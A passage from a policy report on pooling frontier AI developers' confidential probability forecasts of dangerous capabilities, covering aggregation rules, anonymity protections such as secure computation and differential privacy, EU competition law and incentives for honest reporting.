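Developers' results are probably not independent, because developers buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and learn from the same publications. A breakthrough that helps one often helps the others. In the extreme case, a model passes whenever any weaker competitor's model does, and the chance that at least one passes is 60%. Tammet and colleagues describe a rule for interpolating between this case and independence. If the two cases are equally likely, the result is halfway between 60% and the 75% for independence, or about 68%. The true figure could also be above 75% if one company's failure made another's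 success more likely, for example because researchers left the first to join the second.

The mean of 17.5% is the expected share of the six developers that will pass, which is about one developer. As in the earlier example with five developers, we can't use it to answer this question. The geometric mean and the median are even less useful because they don't correspond to any quantity a policymaker would want.

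The 75% figure assumes that each developer's estimate of its own chance is accurate. If the most confident developer is exaggerating and its real chance is 40%, the figure under independence falls to 63% and the minimum to 40%. A single optimistic developer can thus account for most of the result. Asking all six developers about any company's model as well, as suggested under "Writing questions that every developer understands in the same way", could expose this. If their pooled answer to that question were 11% while their answers about themselves implied at least 60%, the most likely explanation would be that the most confident developer was wrong or that the other five didn't know how far ahead it was.

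### Giving some developers more weight

All the rules so far count every developer equally. In a weighted mean, the organiser multiplies each answer by a weight, and the weights add up to one. In Tammet and colleagues' terms, each weight should be the probability that the developer's picture of the world is right. Equal weights are reasonable when the organiser has no evidence about who forecasts best.

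The best-known method for weighting experts by performance is the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Experts estimate some quantities whose true values the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give three values that they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

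Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss those shares by at least as much as the expert did. His information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a minimum get no weight.

Suppose two developers answer ten such questions. For developer A, the four bins contain 0, 5, 4 and 1 of the true values, which gives a calibration score of 0.68. For developer B, they contain 2, 3, 2 and 3, so half the true values are outside its ranges, and its calibration score is 0.014. B's ranges are narrower, which gives it an information score of 1.7 compared with A's 1.0. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.68 for A and 0.024 for B, so A gets 97% of the weight and B gets 3%, because B's narrower ranges do little to offset its poor calibration.

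Researchers have long disagreed about whether these weights improve new forecasts. Early comparisons tested the weighted forecasts on the same questions used to set the weights, which unfairly favoured performance weighting. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen used cross-validation, setting the weights with all but one question and testing them on the one left out, and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this biases the test against performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert answered well lowers that expert's weight in the forecast for that question. Later tests by Cooke and others left out several questions at once and favoured performance weights in most studies.

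Ten questions would be weak grounds for giving one company 97% of the weight in a forecast that its regulator reads. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examines the simpler approach of keeping only the most promising third or two thirds of thirty forecasts on each question. Signals about the forecaster, such as past accuracy, were consistently more useful for choosing which forecasts to keep than signals about the individual forecast. With six developers, keeping the best third would leave forecasts from two companies.

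Organisers can't weight forecasters by their accuracy on questions that won't resolve for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk therefore scored participants partly on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. Hadshar and the institute report that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%. The median among the fifth of experts who best predicted others' forecasts was 3%, but that group had only five members. People who are good at predicting what others think may be good forecasters, or may just share the majority's views. Weighting forecasts by this score would therefore tend to give little weight to a developer with unusual information.

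There is a better case for weighting by computing power, because the companies with the most computing power are likely to know most about the frontier. But the result can depend heavily on which answers those companies gave. Suppose one developer has 40% of the six companies' computing power and the other five have 12% each. The weighted mean is 29% if the largest developer gave the 60% answer, and 13% if it gave the 2% answer.

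Each developer's estimate should get equal weight until the developers have a substantial record on shared questions. Weighting by number of chips is a poor alternative, because having more chips doesn't make a company a better judge, and the largest developers may have the most to gain from a particular answer. Weighting by market share is worse, since it reflects sales of existing models. When each developer has judged its own model, the chance that at least one model passes the danger threshold should be calculated without weights, because a dangerous model from a small company still counts.

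### Combining dates

For questions about when something will happen, the organiser can average probabilities or average dates. Suppose developer A is sure that an event will happen in 2027 or 2028, and developer B is sure that it will happen between the start of 2029 and the end of 2038. Each considers every day in their own range equally likely.

To average probabilities, the organiser picks a date and takes the mean of the two developers' probabilities for it. For the start of 2028, A's probability is 50% and B's is zero, so the mean is 25%. To average dates (also called averaging quantiles), the organiser picks a probability and takes the midpoint of the dates at which the two developers reach it. A's probability reaches 50% at the start of 2028 and B's at the start of 2034, so the midpoint is the start of 2031.

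| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the start of 2028 | 25% | 0% |
| Chance by the start of 2029 | 50% | 17% |
| Median date | Start of 2029 | Start of 2031 |
| 80% range | May 2027 to the start of 2037 | August 2028 to May 2033 |

Averaging dates gives a range half as wide, even though the two developers disagree completely. It also rules out 2027, although A thinks there is an even chance that the event will happen that year. Averaging probabilities keeps both the possibility that A is right and the event is close, and the possibility that B is right and it is years away. This is much more useful for a policymaker who has to prepare for the early case.

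Averaging dates works better when forecasters broadly agree and differ only through small errors. If two developers gave equally wide ranges a few months apart, averaging their dates would keep that width, while averaging their probabilities would widen the range slightly. But averaging dates doesn't work when a forecaster thinks the event may never happen. A developer that gives a 20% chance of "never" has no date for its 90% point, so that date can't be averaged, but its probability for any fixed date can be.

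Organisers can also extend the geometric mean to whole distributions, which gives a geometric pool. Tammet and colleagues use the failure rate of an AI model as an example. One tester sees 12 failures in 20 tasks and another sees 18 in 20. If both testers start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the geometric pool is the same distribution that a single test with 15 failures in 20 would give. Averaging the two distributions instead keeps two separate peaks. For developers A and B, the geometric pool doesn't exist, because each developer rules out every date that the other considers possible.

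Some studies of risk use different rules for different kinds of answer. Lorenz and Fritz combined estimates from their panels of language models by taking the mean for most single values and the median when the estimates were skewed. They also repeated a study in which experts had given 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For that, they used Cooke's model with equal weights, which averages probabilities.

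If A and B are forecasting their own models, neither average gives the date when the first model will succeed. In this example, A's model always succeeds before B's, so the forecast for the first success is the same as A's, which gives a 50% chance by the start of 2028 and certainty by the start of 2029.

### How much the choice of rule matters in practice

Researchers usually compare pooling rules by their Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Satopää and colleagues used forecasts by 44 superforecasters on 123 questions about world events, such as whether France would withdraw troops from Mali by a certain date. Each question had between 17 and 34 forecasts.

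| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The share of the events that happened (19%), used for every event | 0.152 |
| Mean | 0.132 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.128 |
| Satopää and colleagues' rule, which estimates how much information overlaps | 0.123 |

The geometric mean improved on the mean by 3%, and the rule that estimates overlap did so by 7%. These gains are modest and only 23 of the 123 events happened, so a different set of questions might have changed the order. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) had earlier tested an extremised average of log odds with more than 1,300 forecasters, and it beat several common alternatives.

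In other data, the choice of pooling method barely matters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compares ways of pooling ten of the system's forecasts on each question. The mean scored 0.1140, a trimmed mean 0.1142 and the median 0.1138, compared with 0.1182 for a single forecast (lower is better). The system did substantially better when another AI agent looked into the disagreements between the forecasts and tried to resolve them. Human respondents could do this through discussion between rounds.

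*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* points out that the Brier score of the mean forecast is never worse than the average score of the individual forecasts. If the event in the six-developer example happens, the developers' average score is 0.72 and the mean scores 0.68. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.07 and 0.03. Taking the mean therefore beats picking a developer at random, on average, though another rule may still beat the mean.

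These results carry over to six developers only in part. The advantage of pooling over relying on one randomly chosen answer should hold for a group of any size. The ranking of the rules is much less certain:

- One misread question can change the result for six developers, but it hardly affects the mean of 24 forecasters.
- The superforecasters mostly worked from public information, while developers have secrets of very different value.
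- About a fifth of the world events happened. For events with a true probability below 1%, small differences between low answers matter far more, and the tournaments contain little evidence about them.
- An organiser needs many resolved questions to choose an extremising factor, and a new forecast has none.

A small difference in Brier score can also correspond to a large difference in the published figure. If the right probability is 9% and the organiser publishes 17.5%, the figure is almost double what it should be, but the expected score worsens by only 0.007, too little to detect over a few dozen questions. A government that had decided to act once the estimate passed 10% would act if the organiser published the mean, the trimmed mean or the geometric mean, but not if it published the median or the extremised figure.

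### What to publish beside the central figure

For questions about a shared event, the geometric mean of odds, without extremising, seems the best central figure. It did slightly better than the mean on real forecasts, and unlike the median, it responds to a single developer's high answer. However, carelessly low answers can pull it down too far. The organiser should check these with the respondent before the round closes and set a floor for answers in advance, with a lower floor for questions on which an honest answer might be one in a million.

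The median and the mean should appear next to it. When all three are close, readers can see that the choice of rule made little difference. In the example they are 11%, 9% and 17.5%, and the high mean suggests that at least one developer is far more worried than the rest. The organiser should also describe the spread of the answers, as far as confidentiality allows. A published notice might read:

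> Six of the eight invited developers answered this question. Their pooled estimate is 11% (geometric mean of odds, with equal weights and a floor of 0.1%). The median is 9% and the mean is 17.5%. The developers disagreed widely. We chose the pooling rule before the round opened and have not changed it since the last round.

If the organiser extremises at all, it should do so in a separate note with the factor and the starting point. Readers could then see that a factor of 1.5 produces 4.3% from a starting point of 50% but 16% from a starting point of 5%, and judge how far to trust either result.

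For questions about each developer's own model, the organiser should publish the chance that at least one developer succeeds, as a range. In the example, this would be "at least 60%, and about 75% if the developers' results are independent", with a warning that both figures rely on the developers' self-assessments. The organiser could add that about one of the six is expected to succeed. For questions about dates, it should publish the average probability that the event happens by each of several fixed dates, such as the end of each of the next five years, because a single median year would hide the chance that the event comes much sooner.

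## Keeping each developer's answer confidential

Removing every company's name from the answers may not keep them confidential. With perhaps 5 to 15 companies taking part and a public list of signatories, anyone trying to link an answer to a company has few candidates to consider and can often identify the right one with simple arithmetic.

### How published figures reveal an answer

The six answers in the previous section were 2%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Their mean is 17.5%, so they add up to 105 percentage points. Suppose the developer at 60% leaves before the next round and the other five repeat their answers. The new mean is 9%, so those five answers add up to 45. Subtracting 45 from 105 gives the departed developer's answer, 60%.

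The subtraction still works fairly well if the other developers change their answers a little. If each of the five raises its answer by one point, their new mean is 10% and the subtraction gives 55%. Publishing the geometric mean of odds doesn't hide the answer either. The published figures would be 11.1% for six developers and 7.1% for five, and the same calculation with log odds gives 59%.

An organiser can make this worse by trying to help readers compare rounds fairly. It might publish the first round's mean for all six developers and again for the five that stayed. Readers could then calculate the departed developer's answer without assuming that the other five repeated theirs in the second round. Even if the organiser only notes that the mean fell solely because one developer left, readers can infer that answer from the two rounds' means.

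Participants can work out more than the public because they know their own answers. If five of the six developers share their answers with one another, they can subtract those answers from the total of 105 to get the sixth. Fourteen developers out of fifteen could do the same. A developer acting alone learns less. The developer at 2% can calculate that the other five average 20.6%, so at least one rival is above 20%. The developer at 60% can calculate that the others' answers add up to 45, so no rival is above 45%.

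Each extra statistic also reveals something about the individual answers. From the mean, the median and the geometric mean, which the organiser should publish together, a reader can work out that the highest answer is between about 38% and 70%. Adding the trimmed mean of 10.75% would narrow this to between 53% and 62%. The middle four answers would then have to add up to 43%, leaving 62% for the highest and lowest together, and the lowest can't be above the median of 9%. The organiser should therefore choose a few figures in advance and refuse requests for more.

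A published range of "2% to 60%" reveals two of the six developers' exact answers. Leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the answers is no better in such a small group, because the new range of 5% to 20% reveals two other developers' exact answers. Describing the spread in words, such as "the developers disagreed widely", is safer.

The vocabulary in written reasons can reveal which company they came from. A respondent who mentions "CBRN-3", for example, is probably from Anthropic, so the organiser's summary should leave out companies' names for their tiers.

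What companies publish also narrows down which developer could have given an anonymous answer. Under Measure 10.2 of the safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, developers publish summaries of their frameworks where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. If three of six developers leave their timelines in their summaries, an anonymous answer about a developer's own models has only three possible sources left.

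### A trusted collector

The simplest protection is for one organisation, such as the AI Office, a research institute or an accounting firm, to see the answers and publish only the combined result. Two organisations could also split the work. The first would replace the developers' names with codes and pass the answers to the second, which would do the statistics without knowing which developer each code stood for. The second might still guess who gave an unusual answer.

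A collector can also correct mistakes. If a developer writes 0.01%, the collector can ask whether it meant that. But all the answers are then in one place, where a hacker or a dishonest employee could get at them, or a court could order their disclosure.

### Rules from official statistics

Statistical offices face a similar problem when they publish totals for industries with only a few firms. They usually withhold any figure that covers fewer than a minimum number of firms, often three, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. For the AI forecast, four is a reasonable minimum. The organiser could still publish an estimate from four of six developers, and three of those four would have to pool their answers to work out the fourth's.

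The organiser also needs a rule for changes in membership. If one developer leaves, anyone can try to work out its answer by subtracting the group's new total from the old one. If two leave, outsiders can learn only the sum of their answers, but each of the two can subtract its own answer to find the other's. If three leave, none of them can do this alone. Ideally, the organiser would never publish figures for two groups that differ by only one or two developers, but in a group of six this would block publication almost every time the membership changed. A reasonable compromise is to round the published figure more coarsely in those rounds, as long as developers know before they join that leaving after giving an unusual answer may expose it.

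Statistical offices also use dominance rules, which withhold a total when one or two firms account for too much of it. These rules make sense for sales figures, where large firms stand out, but not for probabilities, because the result can depend on which way the question is asked. Suppose the limit for the two largest contributors is 75%. In the example, the two highest answers account for 80 of the 105 points, or 76%, so the organiser would have to withhold the mean. If it asked for the probability that no company will have such a model, the answers would be 98%, 95%, 92%, 90%, 80% and 40%. The two highest would then account for only 39% of the total, so the organiser could publish the mean, even though it gives the same information.

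### Rounding and delayed release

Rounding to whole percentages gives little protection. The published means would be 18% for six developers and 9% for five, which puts the departed developer's answer between 57.5% and 68.5%. Rounding to the nearest five points gives 20% and 10%, which widens the range to between 42.5% and 97.5% but still reveals that the answer was high.

Rounding hides small changes in the industry estimate from readers. For rare events, rounding to the nearest five percentage points would turn almost every estimate into zero. The organiser could instead round to the nearest value on a scale such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%.

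Delaying publication helps because information about an unreleased model loses most of its commercial value once the model is out. But a twelve-month forecast is useless if published a year late, so the organiser should publish the industry estimate promptly and delay only the details, such as the range of answers, for perhaps two years.

### Adding up secret shares

Developers can also calculate their total without showing their answers to anyone, including the organiser. This is a simple form of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their inputs secret.

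Each developer splits its answer into six numbers, called shares. Five are random numbers from 0 to 999, and the sixth makes the last three digits of the sum equal the answer. Suppose developer A's answer is 2% and its random numbers are 417, 86, 952, 305 and 731. These add up to 2,491, so its sixth share is 511, which brings the sum to 3,002. Developer A keeps the first share and sends one of the remaining shares to each of the other five developers, who do the same with their answers.

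| Developer and answer | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Share for D | Share for E | Share for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 | 417 | 86 | 952 | 305 | 731 | 511 |
| B: 5 | 640 | 273 | 118 | 894 | 529 | 551 |
| C: 8 | 75 | 961 | 342 | 687 | 204 | 739 |
| D: 10 | 808 | 159 | 496 | 37 | 623 | 887 |
| E: 20 | 291 | 534 | 870 | 416 | 65 | 844 |
| F: 60 | 953 | 728 | 187 | 542 | 309 | 341 |
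| Last three digits of the sum | 184 | 741 | 965 | 881 | 461 | 873 |

Each developer adds up the shares in its own column and announces only the last three digits of the sum. The six announced numbers add up to 4,105, and its last three digits, 105, are the total of the answers. Dividing 105 by six gives the mean, 17.5%.

Developer B has seen only one of F's shares, 728, and can't infer the 60% from it. Until the developers announce their sums, the other five couldn't work out F's answer even if they pooled all the shares F had sent them. But once they know the total, 105, they can subtract their own answers from it to get F's, as before. Secure computation hides the answers from the collector but doesn't limit what can be inferred from the published result.

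The same method works for other figures. Developers can calculate the geometric mean of their odds by submitting log odds, and the standard deviation (about 20 points here) by submitting the squares of their answers in a second run. The median requires a more complicated procedure because the software has to compare answers without revealing them.

Mistakes are harder to find when nobody sees the individual answers. If F types 600 instead of 60, the mean comes out at 107.5%, so everyone knows there is a mistake but not who made it. If F types 6, the mean is 8.5% and nobody notices. The software can reject impossible entries like 600 before splitting them, but it can't detect that a plausible entry like 6 is a mistake.

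### Where secure computation has been tried

*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed a similar method for banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Before 2010, even large institutions such as AIG and Lehman Brothers didn't have to report their leverage or other critical risk data to any regulator. Banks don't want competitors to see such figures, but regulators and investors could have used totals across banks as an early warning.

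In this version, every pair of banks exchanges random numbers. Each bank adds the numbers it received to its secret figure and subtracts the ones it sent. When the banks publish and add up the results, the random numbers cancel out. Abbe and colleagues demonstrated this with the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. These figures were already public, so the demonstration gives little evidence about whether banks would agree to take part. The method guarantees secrecy only if all the banks follow the procedure and none of them collude, and it does not ensure that they enter true figures.

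Employers in Boston have used secure computation with real confidential data. Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity* recounts that the city's mayor had heard a study of the gender pay gap would require companies to give their payroll data to a third party. Azer Bestavros, a computer scientist at the university, suggested that companies mask their pay totals with huge random numbers. *Secure multi-party computation for analytics deployed as a lightweight web application* reports that the university's researchers built a web application for people with little expertise and no special equipment, and that employers used it in 2015 and 2016.

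One resulting report covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned (Brown, *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*). The Boston Women's Workforce Council runs the study every two years and sees only the combined results, according to its page *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis*. In 2023 the council found that the gap had narrowed from 30 cents to 21 (Wojtanik, 2023, *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*). Boston University has since extended the method to employers across Massachusetts, according to its *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*.

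So ordinary companies can use the method repeatedly. But more than 200 employers have joined the Boston scheme, and one company's payroll is much harder to pick out among 200 than one developer's answer among six. The Open Data Institute's *PETs in Practice*, a case study of the Boston project, also notes that there are few other examples to learn from.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one developer's answer from a published figure, even if they know all the other answers. The organiser adds enough random noise to the result that changing one developer's answer changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

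With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to have answered 0% or 100%. After seeing the published figure, the rival can be at most 73% sure which answer the developer gave, because the odds can rise from one to one to at most 2.7 to one.

A common choice is Laplace noise, which is usually small but occasionally large. The organiser sets its scale by dividing the largest effect that one answer can have by ε. If one of six developers changes its answer from 0% to 100%, the mean rises by a sixth. With ε = 1, the scale is therefore:

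(1/6) / 1 ≈ 0.17, or about 17 percentage points

The average size of the noise equals its scale, so the noise would on average be about as large as the 17.5% estimate. The published figure would have a 50% chance of falling between about 6% and 29%, and a 17% chance of falling below zero.

Reducing the scale to one percentage point would require an ε of about 17. The factor would then be more than ten million, which is hardly a guarantee. With ε = 1, the organiser would need 100 developers to get noise that small. Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable* says the university's platform also adds a small amount of noise to protect against re-identification and still gives very accurate results. That is much easier with hundreds of employers.

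Asking several questions makes the problem worse because the privacy losses add up. If the organiser publishes estimates for four risks twice a year and wants a total ε of 1 for the year, each of the eight figures gets an ε of 1/8. The noise then has a scale of 133 percentage points. The organiser could reduce the noise by lowering every answer above 10% to 10%, but the 60% answer would then count the same as a 10% answer, and the mean before adding noise would be 7.5%.

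Differential privacy is therefore impractical for this forecast. It would be better to use an independent collector, require at least four answers, publish only a short list of rounded figures and delay publishing the range. Developers that don't trust any collector could use secure computation for the totals, but nobody could then check their answers.

### Anonymity from whom

Developers may want to hide their answers from the public, from rivals or from the regulator. These audiences already know different things, so a protection that works against one may fail against another.

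| Audience | What it already knows | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The published figures and companies' public statements | Few figures, coarse rounding |
| Rivals | All of that, their own answers and what they heard in discussions | A larger group, and a collector that never shows them individual answers |
| AI Office | Signatories' unredacted frameworks | Keeping individual answers outside the Office |

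Answers are hardest to hide from the AI Office. Suppose the six answers are about developers' own models. Five match the estimates in the companies' frameworks, but the developer that answered 60% wrote 30% in its framework. The AI Office can calculate that the six framework estimates have a mean of 12.5%. If the published mean is 17.5%, the Office knows that the anonymous answers are 30 percentage points higher in total. It doesn't know which company is responsible, but it can ask all six to explain.

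Secure computation wouldn't prevent this, and the AI Office could also get a developer's answer more directly. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for information it needs to assess compliance, which might include the developer's answer to the questionnaire. The Office could promise in writing not to ask for individual answers or use them for enforcement, though it is unlikely to promise to ignore evidence of a serious breach. How much such a promise would encourage honest answers is a separate question.

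### Following a forecaster without a name

To score forecasters over time, an organiser has to know which answers came from the same forecaster. The European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia give each participant in their surveys of professional forecasters a fixed identification number, and publish the individual forecasts with these numbers instead of names. This lets researchers follow one forecaster for years.

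The AI forecast could use codes in the same way. Suppose "Developer 4" gives three events probabilities of 60%, 30% and 80%, and the first and third happen. Its Brier scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, an average of about 0.10. Without a code, the organiser could score the group in each round but could not tell whether the same developer kept doing well.

A fixed code also means that anyone who identifies a developer once can identify all its answers. If Developer 4 has no entry for the third round, and only one company has said publicly that it skipped that round, readers can easily tell that the company is Developer 4. Lists of participants can help people match companies to codes. The Philadelphia Fed thanks many of its forecasters by name, which is fairly safe with dozens of participants but would be risky with six.

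Questions about developers' own models can also reveal which developer a label refers to. If a testing laboratory names the only company whose model passed, and only Developer 4's question resolved as "yes", readers can identify Developer 4.

The collector should therefore keep the codes and the individual answers, calculate the scores itself, and send each developer only its own score. It can publish the group's average score. Issuing new codes every two years would limit the damage from a leak. However, each published record would then end after 16 forecasts, because each half-yearly round has four questions.

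### Competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from restricting competition through agreements or coordination. Exchanging information can violate it even if the companies never agree on prices. In 2019 the Portuguese competition authority fined 14 banks a total of €225 million for exchanging confidential information, including planned changes to their loan margins, every month for more than ten years. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an exchange that reveals competitors' future behaviour can be illegal without proof that it affected the market, but left the Portuguese court to decide whether this one was illegal (press release *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years*, 2024).

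A developer's estimate of when it will have a more capable model is close to this kind of information. In a contribution to the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), the EU lists future product characteristics among the subjects of illegal exchanges and notes that a single meeting can be enough to break the law. So a forecast held only twice a year isn't automatically safe.

Combined figures are usually less of a problem than individual ones, but in a "tight and stable oligopoly" even combined figures may help companies coordinate. The market for the most advanced models has few competitors, but their products and relative positions change quickly, so it isn't clear how far this warning applies. If the published estimate suggested that any developer was unlikely to reach the next level within a year, a company that had planned to hurry might slow down. The AI Office might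 welcome that, but a competition authority might see it as weaker competition to innovate.

The AI Office's support wouldn't exempt information sharing between developers from Article 101. Exchanges that the law requires are exempt, but according to the EU's contribution to the OECD, Article 101 still applies when authorities merely encourage companies to share information. The Code doesn't create an exemption either. Its recitals allow agreements to share risk information only if those agreements protect sensitive information and comply with EU law.

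Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, companies that pool data should see only their own information and the final combined result, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, adds that an independent trustee can manage the pool. Respondents to the AI forecast should therefore receive only a mean or median between rounds, not a list of anonymous individual answers. When developers are forecasting their own models, the need to limit what competitors learn about each other is another reason to withhold even that figure until the round closes.

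The organiser can also be liable if it knowingly helps competitors exchange sensitive information. If a competition authority objected, the companies could argue that the benefits justify the exchange, but they would have to show that they shared no more than necessary. That is easier to show if no company saw a rival's individual answer.

### Confidentiality under the AI Act and access to documents

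According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the AI Act's confidentiality rules, everyone involved in applying the Act should protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain in their work. These rules may not cover an outside organiser, so developers should have a contract with it that sets out who may see the answers, what they may use them for and when they must delete them.

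The AI Office could keep a developer's answer secret from the public and rivals and still use it to decide which company to investigate. The recital also lists effective implementation of the Act among the interests to protect.

Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens and residents can request documents that the Commission holds, including those it has received from companies. If the AI Office had a spreadsheet of the developers' answers, a journalist could request it. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It would probably refuse here, but the journalist could challenge the decision in court and would have a reasonable argument that the public should know about catastrophic risks.

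Readers could still match the answers to companies if the spreadsheet were released with the names blacked out. The safest course is for the AI Office to receive only the figures that the organiser publishes, and for an independent collector to keep the rest.

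## Getting developers to report what they believe

Confidentiality removes some of the risk of giving an honest answer, but it doesn't give a developer a reason to be honest. A company that wants a low industry estimate can help lower it by giving a low answer, even if nobody learns what it said.

### Why a company might not say what it believes

No developer has answered the questionnaire yet, so the motives in this table are inferences from the companies' interests, not observed behaviour.

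| Motive | Effect on the answer | Does anonymity help? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding early reviews and costly safeguards | Lower | Yes, if the AI Office can't see the answer |
| Leaving no evidence for a court to use after an accident | Lower | Not much, because the company's own files contain the answer |
| Reassuring investors | Lower | Mostly |
| Discouraging new rules for the industry | Lower | No, because the published figure is what matters |
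| Looking advanced to customers and recruits | Higher | Mostly |
| Encouraging rules that also bind rivals | Higher | No, because the published figure is what matters |
| Saving staff time | Either | No, it makes carelessness easier |

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that people at these companies are more worried than they say in public. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he wrote that executives and researchers hold back in public and are much more candid in private. This is one person's account, and he thinks both companies are acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, so not everyone holds back. Neither was describing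 official estimates. But if Coxon is right, an answer that lawyers and press officers have approved will probably be closer to the company's public statements than to what its staff think.

The evidence that developers have a motive to give high estimates is less direct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. A company with such a condition could benefit from a high industry estimate. This motive should be weaker in the EU, where, according to Digital Magazin, the company would have to document which competitor's model it is responding to.

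The pressure also depends on the question, since a company may want to play down its own progress and exaggerate everyone else's. Suppose all six developers give their own models a 10% chance of passing the network test, but each says there is an 80% chance that at least one of the six will pass. If each model had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one passing would be at most 60%, so these answers can't all be right. The organiser can't tell from this whether the companies are hiding their own progress or honestly overrating their rivals, but can ask them about the discrepancy.

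Some developers may not try very hard. A careful answer could take 60 hours of staff time, while copying a figure from the company's safety framework takes minutes. A copied figure that is 12 percentage points off shifts the mean of six answers by only two points, and outsiders can't tell which developer submitted it.

### What the Brier score can and can't do

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they state their true belief. The Brier score is one such rule. Suppose a developer believes that an event has probability p but reports q. If the event happens, its score is (1 − q)². If it doesn't, its score is q². By the developer's own belief, the expected score is:

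p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The developer's answer doesn't affect the last term, p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is the expected loss from misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. A developer that believes 20% and reports 20% expects a score of 0.16. If it reports 5%, it expects 0.1825, which is worse by 0.15², or 0.0225.

The organiser could tie money to the score by paying each developer €1 million per question, minus €1 million times its Brier score. A developer that believes the probability is 20% but reports 5% would then lose €22,500 on average. But suppose the lower answer makes a delay to its next model one percentage point less likely, and such a delay would cost it €50 million. Reporting 5% would then save the developer €500,000 on average. To make honest reporting more profitable, the organiser would have to multiply the payment by more than 22 for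 every question and every developer.

Small lies cost even less, because the loss grows with the square of the lie's size. A company that believes 20% but reports 19% loses €100. If it gains €1,000 for each percentage point it takes off its answer, it does best by reporting 15%. If it gains €4,000 a point, it does best by reporting 0%. Scoring alone is therefore far too weak to keep a company honest when it cares about the result.

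Scoring forecasts may work better against carelessness. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes an experiment in which people guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could do unpaid extra work to see another marble. People paid for correct guesses did the most extra work, and people with no reward for accuracy did the least. The extra work made their guesses more accurate. For a developer with no strong feelings about the answer, even a private score from the organiser might be enough reason to spend an afternoon on the forecast.

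An organiser can easily undo a proper score's incentive for honesty, for example by recognising only the best forecaster. Suppose ten developers all believe an event has a 40% chance of happening. If they all report 40%, they share first place. If one reports 30% instead, it wins outright whenever the event doesn't happen, which it believes has a 60% chance. Lehmann found that many experiments on honest reporting had made this mistake by paying bonuses only to the top scorers.

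Scoring can also reward exaggeration when questions stay open for several rounds. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) analyses a score that some forecasting websites use. If a question was due to run for 100 days but the event happens after ten, people who forecast during those ten days are scored as if they had taken part the whole time. Early forecasts therefore count for more if the event happens soon, so forecasters score best by reporting a higher probability than they believe. Forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 followed roughly this pattern.

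The same could happen in a half-yearly survey. Suppose a question runs for four rounds, and the organiser averages each developer's scores over the rounds held before the question resolves. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the event happens before round two, a 10% chance that it happens only after round four, and an 80% chance that it never happens. Its honest answer in round one is 20%. But that answer determines its whole score if the event happens before round two, and only a quarter of its score otherwise, so it would get the best expected score by answering 38%. The organiser can solve this problem by giving every forecast the same weight, however long the question stays open.

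### How far one answer can move the estimate

The six developers' honest answers were 2%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The table shows what happens if the developer at 60% reports 0% instead, or if the developer at 2% reports 90%. The organiser replaces 0% with a floor of 0.1% when calculating the geometric mean.

| Rule | Honest answers | 60% becomes 0% | 2% becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.5% | 7.5% | 32.2% |
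| Median | 9% | 6.5% | 15% |
| Trimmed mean | 10.75% | 6.25% | 24.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.1% | 3.6% | 25.7% |

The median moves least in both cases. Whatever the developer at 60% reports, the median stays between 6.5% and 9%, so an honest report of 60% has no more effect than a report of 10% would. A rule that limits the damage from a lie also limits the benefit of private information. The geometric mean, which otherwise seems the best central figure, is the easiest of the four to push down in relative terms, which is another reason to publish the median beside it.

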